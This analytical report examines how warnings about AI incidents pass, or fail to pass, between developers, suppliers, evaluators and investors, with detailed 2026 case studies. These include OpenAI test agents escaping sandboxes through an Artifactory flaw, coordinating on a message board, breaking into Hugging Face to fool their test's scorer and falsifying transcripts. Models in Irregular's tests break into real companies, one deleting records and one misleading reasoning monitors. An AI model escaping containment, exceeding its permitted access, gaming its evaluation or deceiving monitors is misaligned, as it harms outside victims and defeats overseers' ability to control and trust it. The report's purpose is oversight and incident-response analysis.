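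A member of the public may also have had a useful signal. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot had answered, "You cannot report me to anyone." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes an outside observer's comment that the Microsoft representative who handled the post had no idea what was going on. Nearly three months later, Bing's new chatbot gave the journalist Kevin Roose similarly unsettling answers. The New York Times put the exchange on its front page, and Microsoft limited how long users could chat.

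Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If that is right, complaints from field tests are especially valuable, and Microsoft already had one on its own website. It is unclear how this complaint relates to the unapproved test. Microsoft said that Sydney used "earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing. Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, then, and Microsoft's engineers may have known about the problem from their own records. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first reveal the testing in India or what it might have found there, which made it hard for outsiders to judge.

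OpenAI did give Microsoft one important warning. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, also based on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead anyway. A contractual right for OpenAI to delay the launch might have made a difference, but a duty to warn would not have, since Microsoft already had the warning.

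### External evaluators

External evaluators see how a model responds when someone deliberately tries to make it do something dangerous, often before the public can use it. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) describes how OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the outside testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months. In that time a specialist can find that a model answers a dangerous question, but it is much harder to establish how often it does so or whether a later version still does.

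The GPT-4 testers also lacked information about the eventual product. Those who spoke to the Financial Times worried about plug-ins, which connect a model to outside sources of information. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, said the system was frozen and could not learn or remember, and asked what would happen if OpenAI gave it access to the internet. OpenAI replied that it had tested plug-ins before launching them, but the outside testers could not judge whether those tests were adequate unless OpenAI showed them the results. The testers had reason to worry, since live internet access later turned Anthropic's 2026 security tests into real break-ins.

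Release dates can shorten the work further. In 2024 OpenAI fitted its safety evaluations of GPT-4o into about a week. In an article carried by the Sun Journal, a company representative said that staff had rehearsed beforehand and had booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. If the results were alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that it had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because OpenAI would not have to choose between cancelling the launch and ignoring a bad result. But a week leaves little time to repeat an odd result, and an outside evaluator on that schedule would have even less time to understand it.

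Evaluators normally work under confidentiality agreements, though the GPT-4 testers who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2023, the month after the model's release, were evidently free by then to discuss at least part of their work. An evaluator under such an agreement can still tell the developer what it has found, and the developer is usually the company that most needs to know. But confidentiality makes it harder to warn the businesses that will use the model, or to ask another evaluator whether it has seen the same thing. An evaluator that speaks without permission risks losing future work and, more seriously for its research, early access to the next model.

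### Data vendors

A data vendor can notice faults in the data it supplies and leaks from its own systems. A rater paid by the vendor may read thousands of a model's answers before the public sees any. But raters work on whatever the vendor assigns, usually without knowing how the developer will use their ratings or whether other raters have seen the same fault. This follows from how the work is organised. No well-documented case from these years shows a rater catching a serious hazard, though the evidence about leaks is better.

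OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study activity on its website for API customers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI received the affected data on 25 November, 16 days later, and published a notice the next day. The dataset may have included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

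Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating at some point in the 16 days between detecting the breach and handing over the data, but OpenAI's notice does not date that first message, so it does not show how long Mixpanel kept quiet. (*OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data*, on the technology site All Things How, puts the detection on 8 November, which would make it 17 days.) If the first message came within a day or two, OpenAI knew for about two weeks that something was wrong but not whom it affected. If it came just before the data, OpenAI had no warning for most of that time. A deadline for handing over the data would address the first problem, and a deadline for the initial warning would address the second. A clause on upstream notice, meaning a duty for a supplier or user to tell the responsible company about an incident, should set both.

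OpenAI could hardly have discovered the breach alone, because the attacker never entered its systems. Only Mixpanel, the analytics company that was breached, could tell which of its customers' data had been taken. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reported that the attack began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers. An OpenAI customer who received a suspicious email afterwards would have had no reason to connect it with Mixpanel, which they had probably never heard of.

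OpenAI's first public account was incomplete, even though the company had the data. On 19 December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API site. OpenAI said it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else, so the omission was in the public notice.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after reviewing the incident, but did not say whether the reason was Mixpanel's security, the speed of its notice, or both. The reason affects when other vendors will report breaches. A vendor has some reason to wait until it is certain of a breach if its client drops every vendor that reports one, but it has a reason to report early if the client is known to treat late reporting much more harshly than the breach itself.

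A larger case followed in 2026. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack came through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to AI services. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A lawsuit described by The Next Web (2026) dates the LiteLLM incident to 27 March and alleges that it exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

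Mercor supplied the AI companies and was itself harmed through one of its own suppliers, so the AI companies were two steps away from the source of the problem. A contract with OpenAI could require Mercor to report an incident quickly, but Mercor would first have to learn of it. The maintainers of free software may have no contract with the companies that depend on it, and no list of them.

The AI companies needed above all to know what the attackers had taken from Mercor. Alger (2026) reported in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic, Confirms Data Breach* that the allegedly stolen material on a leak site included Slack information, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A developer would worry most about project instructions, because these could show rivals how it trains its models. In early April, nobody had publicly confirmed whether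 the attackers had any. Meta paused its work with Mercor and said nothing in public, while OpenAI and other developers were still investigating, according to LLMBase's *Meta Pauses Mercor Partnership After Data Breach Exposes AI Training Secrets* (2026).

Each developer could investigate its own projects but had no obvious right to learn what had happened to a competitor's. Mercor presumably owed every customer confidentiality, even though the customers shared a problem. Other developers could see that Meta had paused, but not whether it had found something or was only being careful.

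### Investors and directors

Investors rely on what a company's managers tell them. Directors largely do too, even though they have the right to ask questions. Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 to 2023, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She told jurors that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Sam Altman was telling them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

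Altman reportedly wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review by the joint board with Microsoft, but OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this. A director who heard only from Altman would not have known about the disagreement. Boards can reduce this risk with little effort by hearing directly from the people who carry out or approve safety reviews.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no formal role in its governance. It knew about the India test because it had run it. If Hagey's account is right, that test was one of the things that had damaged the directors' trust in Altman. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a specific explanation for Altman's dismissal in November 2023 beyond the public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid", according to GeekWire.

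An investor may instead have a board observer, who attends meetings without voting. Microsoft gained an observer at OpenAI after Altman's return but had given up the position by July 2024. Meyer (2024) welcomed the absence of both companies in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s board meetings*. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were by then examining the ties between AI companies and the large cloud hosts. Their concern is reasonable, since an investor that competes with the company could learn its plans. But an incident report does not have to include prices or product plans, so a company could send one to its investors without inviting them to every meeting.

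Investment contracts often include information rights, which entitle an investor to certain company documents. These are usually accounts and budgets, because the rights are meant to help investors value their stake. Neither would necessarily show a failed safety test. Even an investor that received the test results might not be assigned to check them for danger. Anadarko and MOEX, for example, had live data from the Macondo well but were not assigned to monitor it for danger.

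Shareholders of listed companies have somewhat stronger protection. Since December 2023, American securities rules have generally given a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers breaches of information systems, so dangerous advice from a model would not trigger it alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed between 2022 and 2025, and investors in private developers had to rely on their contracts and the company's goodwill. An investor that learned of a serious incident and made it public would probably reduce the value of its own shares.

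### Signals and duties compared

In the last column, "documented" marks practices that companies or researchers have described publicly. Contracts differ and most are private, so "inferred" marks what seems likely from the relationship.

| Party | Visible signal | Missing context | Contractual duty to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host renting out computers | Account details, hardware use, power, network traffic | The customer's code and data; what the customer intended | Documented: hosts share some records to prevent fraud. Inferred: they must report breaches of their own systems, but not suspicions about a customer's model |
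| Cloud host selling a ready-made model | Prompts and answers that its filters flag | How the developer trained the model; what other hosts see | Inferred: depends on its agreement with the developer |
| API customer | Harmful answers in its own product and what followed | Whether other customers see the same; whether the model is at fault | Inferred: may have to report misuse of its account, but not necessarily a harmful answer |
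| External evaluator | Dangerous behaviour during tests | Later versions; the finished product; the developer's own results | Inferred: must report findings to the developer and needs permission to tell others |
| Data vendor | Leaks from its systems; faults in the data | How the developer uses the data; what a leak reveals to rivals | Documented: Mixpanel notified OpenAI. Inferred: contracts are more likely to require notice of leaks than of faulty data |
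| Investor | Board papers, accounts, public filings | Raw test results; anything managers leave out | Inferred: usually none, since its contract mainly entitles it to receive information |

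## The Hugging Face intrusion: two companies investigating one incident, May to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Hugging Face investigated an attack by an unknown intruder, while OpenAI investigated odd behaviour in its test systems. The companies didn't discover that they were dealing with the same incident until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them.

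Judging by the detailed accounts both companies later published, most of the delay did not come from the division of knowledge between them. People at OpenAI had seen warnings since May.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI ran these tests in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to have little or no internet access. The agents needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a software store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and answered them, using the store as a message board.

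By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. These are the earliest signs anyone at OpenAI is known to have seen, about 46 days before data first leaked from Hugging Face.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a search for open connections) inside OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but advised that the test could continue. The staff had the facts but underestimated their seriousness. Their mistake is easier to understand because an agent scanning for openings during a hacking test looks a lot like an agent doing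 its job.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by early 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

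OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time. Yet one team had seen it in late May, and the on-call staff had identified it in late June. OpenAI has not explained where the information stopped. Perhaps nobody reported it upward (an unsent signal), or somebody did and the recipient never took it in (an unread one). This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. The leaders learned of an outage and a software flaw, which their staff were fixing competently, but not of the observation that would have made the flaw look much more serious.

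### What JFrog learned

OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, one day after its responders found the damage. This is the only useful message that one company is known to have sent another before the break-in.

Software security has a well-established routine for such reports, which probably helped. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker fixes it before anyone publishes the details. There was no comparable routine for reporting that agents meant to be isolated from one another were cooperating. As Turner's account would suggest, OpenAI's staff handled the software security part of the problem much better than the cooperation between agents.

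JFrog could not have noticed the behaviour itself because OpenAI's copy of Artifactory was separate from JFrog's cloud service, so it depended on OpenAI to tell it about the attack. A quick repair of the reported flaw would not have been enough, because the agents got out again through a different flaw that nobody had known about. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that by late July JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI may have found some of them only while investigating.

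### What Hugging Face saw

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there that afternoon. By 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which means two to five days after the first leak. The company's software detected the intrusion by using AI to connect separate security signals. Hugging Face wrote that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a signal went unread over the weekend inside Hugging Face itself.

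Hugging Face knew by then that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It suggested that someone had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It did not mention the possibility of a developer's own test. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software.

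Other AI companies also briefly received part of the evidence when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. If the filters had referred the requests to a person, a provider might have learned that a customer was under attack, but its staff would have been reading very sensitive data. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the attack records private.

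Those records contained more than 17,000 actions, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, so Hugging Face could establish what the agents did but had to infer why. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI has described the agents as looking for solutions to their test online. But the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was secondary. Knowing what an intruder was after helps a victim decide which data to check first.

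### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected any of OpenAI's data.

The two companies were now talking, and Hugging Face may already have found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Hugging Face later reported that the name had appeared in its investigation, but OpenAI's account does not include the date of that discovery. If Hugging Face had found the name by 17 July and someone there had recognised it, the company could have settled the matter by asking OpenAI one question in reply.

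OpenAI's investigation began two days later. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory, which staff traced to ExploitGym. By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders followed the activity to an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from it.

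On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that it had found both OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in its evidence. OpenAI described this exchange at the Black Hat security conference in August, and it is Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

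This is a clear case of unmatched signals. Each company knew that AI agents had misbehaved, but that was too general to connect the two investigations. Connecting them required exact details that both companies could look up, in this case two credentials, a server name and an account. Hugging Face's public notice led to the conversation on 17 July, but OpenAI would have had reason to report the stolen credentials even without the notice.

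If the companies had made the connection sooner, they might have prevented much of the damage at OpenAI, though not the breach at Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July. On 19 July the agents took control of a group of OpenAI's machines and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a protected store. OpenAI would presumably have stopped the tests before then if the companies had made the connection on 17 July.

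OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, soon after finding out, that its models were responsible for the intrusion. The announcement led Anthropic to review transcripts of its own tests.

### Modal and the owners of exposed accounts

The agents also used systems or accounts belonging to several other organisations. One was Modal, a cloud platform on which a customer had set up a sandbox for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The agents first ran code in the sandbox on 9 July, about 44 hours before the first leak at Hugging Face, and used it as a base for the attack.

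Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in the sandbox and that Modal's own platform was not compromised, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This open access made it hard for Modal to tell an intruder from a permitted user. The customer was better placed to notice, but its identity is not public. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers who created the tests, did not know who had set the sandbox up. An outsider who noticed the problem would have had to ask Modal to warn the customer.

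OpenAI calls the outside storage service only "Organization 1". On 9 July, agents found a user's login for the service in a public archive of leaked text. They used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack material. OpenAI found no sign that they had harmed the service itself, but until OpenAI names the service, its other users cannot tell whether they should check their accounts.

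The agents found tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. On 10 July, fourteen of these tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website, which their owners presumably did not know. Hugging Face could in principle have searched its public datasets for working tokens and cancelled them without any information from OpenAI.

None of the four kinds of failure fits these cases well, because nobody at Modal, at the storage service or among the token owners is known to have noticed anything. Their records contained traces of the attack, but a duty to pass on warnings only helps if someone recognises such traces as a warning.

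### Where the time went

The intervals in this table overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Interval | Length | Where the delay arose | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board (about 26 May) to first leak at Hugging Face (11 July) | About 46 days | Inside OpenAI | Unsent or unread |
| On-call staff let the test continue (27 June) to first leak | 14 days | Inside OpenAI | Misread |
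| Responders find the store compromised (5 July) to first leak | 6 days | Inside OpenAI | Misread, partly because leaders did not know about the message board |
| First leak to detection by Hugging Face (13 to 16 July) | 2 to 5 days | Inside Hugging Face | Probably unread |
| First leak to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days | Inside OpenAI | None of the four: its monitoring did not raise the alarm |
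| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to the match (20 July) | 4 days | Between the companies, and inside OpenAI until 19 July | Unmatched |
| OpenAI's alert to the first steps to stop the tests (19 July) | 5½ hours | Inside OpenAI | None of the four: response time |
| The match to OpenAI's announcement (21 July) | 1 day | Inside OpenAI | None |

About 55 days passed between the first observation by OpenAI's staff and the match with Hugging Face. The division between the companies can explain at most the last seven days, or about 13%, counting from the earliest day Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion. Counting from Hugging Face's public disclosure, it can explain four days, or 7%. Both figures overstate the effect of the division, because OpenAI's security staff had not noticed the new activity before 19 July and so had little to compare.

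A rule about what companies must tell each other would have applied too late in the chain of communication to help, as with the cement risks that BP's engineers did not stress to people on the rig.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". How bad the June decision was depends partly on how unusual the alert looked. If port sweeps occurred in every hacking test and were nearly always harmless, most people would have let the test continue. OpenAI has not published the number of similar alerts it received, so nobody outside the company can judge how unusual this one was.

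OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The earlier warning would have helped only if the team had then stopped the tests, but on 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the test run. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, and this change may matter more than the extended monitoring.

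OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who may stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected outsiders. Only the last of these directly concerns other companies, which is reasonable because most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

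The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. That method was likely to miss anything the company had not thought to look for. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected because the agents had used the main message board. To check the coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

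The investigation still had weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two involved in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They could not question the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that were found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

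The agreed scope was a more serious limit than any of these on finding out who knew what. The investigation covered seven questions about the agents: which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. METR explained that OpenAI had formally set it at 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and the earlier behaviour during training. The investigators therefore did not examine why nothing came of the observation in May or why staff let the test continue in June. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

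Whether this counts as an independent investigation is disputed. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR reported that these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it indicated otherwise. It also admitted that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. Critics replied that nobody should call an investigation independent when the company under investigation controls its scope, its access and parts of its text.

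Both sides have a point. The findings about the agents are credible because they are detailed, mostly unflattering to OpenAI, and based on far more data than any other outsider has had. But the only evidence about the missed warnings inside the company is OpenAI's own account. METR could only ask for information, whereas after Macondo the Justice Department could sue to enforce the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas to Transocean. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, which may eventually bring out documents about the decisions in May and June.

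### What outsiders pieced together

Each published account covers a different period. OpenAI's goes back to the spring, METR's concentrates on one week, and Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The security site breached.company compared these accounts with JFrog's and found that they agreed on the forensic evidence. This agreement supports their accounts of the break-in, but METR, Hugging Face and JFrog could not see what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

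*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI's August report had already mentioned that day, when an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed token to search Hugging Face for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used six more exposed tokens to create files and a relay for internet traffic on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July intrusion, and nothing it has published shows a continuous attack over two months. "Infiltrated" is therefore too strong a word for the 13 May search. Even so, both episodes could have warned either company that agents would use other people's credentials.

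Outside researchers went further using only public information. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov, Will Tom and others, appeared on 25 September. The agents had staged much of their work on public websites and left a good deal of it there. The researchers found, among other things, that agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face and had searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test. They published the evidence as a dataset, so other companies can search it for their own accounts and addresses without waiting for OpenAI to contact them.

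## One testing contractor and four AI developers, January to September 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar behaviour. It found that its Claude models had broken into real companies during exercises built by the contractor Irregular. Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and models from all three had done the same. The first of these break-ins happened in January, but judging by the companies' published accounts, nobody at any of the five noticed one until late July.

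### What Irregular built

The exercises were capture-the-flag tests, in which a model receives a fictional story and has to break into another machine on the network and fetch a hidden piece of data, the flag. For these tests, developers switch off many of a product's usual safeguards to see what the model could do without them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a typical assignment takes 48 to 72 hours and involves at least thousands of runs, usually on the model awaiting release and an older one for comparison.

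Most of the published break-ins came from a scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website that used it. Models received the name and the internal addresses of the simulated machines, and nearly all of them stayed inside the simulation. But the machines had a live internet connection, and in a handful of runs a model attacked the real website.

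Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found that it could reach the real company, and assumed this was its intended target. It took passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records, a detail it had left out of its July account.

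Three more Anthropic runs went wrong in other ways. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use to install their tools, and used credentials it collected that way to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

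The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional company's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

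| Developer | What its models entered | When | When the developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside systems in four separate incidents | One in January, the others from April on | 30 July (three incidents) and 9 September (the fourth) |
| OpenAI | One website | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside organisation's system | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | May | 18 September |

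### How the false assumption survived

Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines Irregular built had access. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and wrote that neither had known of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review in July.

It is still unclear exactly what they had misunderstood. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the access was unintentional, but a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how these "typically internet-enabled evaluations" would run. Irregular's engineers may have considered a connection normal and not known what Anthropic's prompt said. In that case, anyone who compared the prompt with the network settings would have found the contradiction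 in minutes. Alternatively, everyone may have believed the connection was off. Comparing documents would not have revealed that mistake, and somebody would have had to try to reach an outside address from the test machine.

Neither check is difficult. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that both companies could have tested every route to the internet before the exercises began. Like the bridging document at Macondo, their arrangement evidently did not settle the point on which a serious accident depended.

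The transcripts contained plain warnings. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. When Mythos 5 met a check for automated sign-ups on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but rejected the idea one step later. These warnings went unread, although Anthropic kept the transcripts and could have searched them at any time.

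Irregular's explanation is that a hacking test produces enormous logs full of suspicious activity, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything a model is supposed to do. The real attacks also tended to come late, after hundreds of steps. This reasonably explains why staff did not spot one more attack among thousands. It explains less well why nobody spotted the outside connections, because even one such connection is an anomaly on a network that is meant to be closed. But if Irregular's staff thought the network was open, those connections would have looked normal to them, while Anthropic's staff had no reason to look for any.

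### Who told whom, and how quickly

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It searched 141,006 runs and by Friday had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected companies. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and its spokesperson later said the company had notified all the "relevant labs" before the end of the month.

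So a warning that had gone unnoticed since January passed from Anthropic through Irregular to a competitor within five days of being discovered. Irregular passed on OpenAI's own results and, according to OpenAI, also told it about related incidents at other developers. Client confidentiality evidently did not stop Irregular from telling one client that others had the same problem, though it is unclear how much detail it gave.

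The public found out much more slowly. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each confirmed incidents, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that its spokesperson would not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had notified every affected developer in late July. If so, it already knew about Google when the reporter asked, and could have said, without naming anyone, that there were others and that it had told all of them.

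Irregular seems to have published its own post later in August. It wrote there that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". A reader would reasonably have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete, but Google had not yet commented.

Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the contractor on changes to its testing. Google gave no public reason for waiting about seven weeks. It may have wanted to finish its investigation, or it may have seen little to gain from speaking once Irregular had closed the connection and the victims knew.

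*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the staggered announcements distorted what people learned. News coverage treated them as separate breakouts by different models, so they looked like four independent pieces of evidence when they largely concerned one problem at one supplier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), for example, described "a growing string of disclosures". A joint statement in early August would have prevented this misreading and let Irregular's other clients see at once whether they were among those affected.

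### The incident Anthropic missed

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to examine runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained the January break-in. The original problem was that Anthropic did not know which machines were online, and its first search was incomplete for the same reason.

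Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR's study of the Hugging Face intrusion had also been incomplete. In both cases, an outsider's request for records led the developer to look where it had not looked before, so outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches any conclusions.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

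That is reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude can judge Claude. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitors accepted this too. The wide search did catch that incident, but a subtler case that nobody already knew about would have been a harder test.

METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. This access is broader than METR's access at OpenAI, where the agreed questions did not cover the company's own response. The initial eight-week term would have run until about early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early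 December.

A METR publication from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from the incident investigation. It relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers had none of the access promised for the investigation, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although they reported that it removed nothing. The review therefore cannot confirm or correct Anthropic's account of what happened at Irregular.

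### What the victims and bystanders knew

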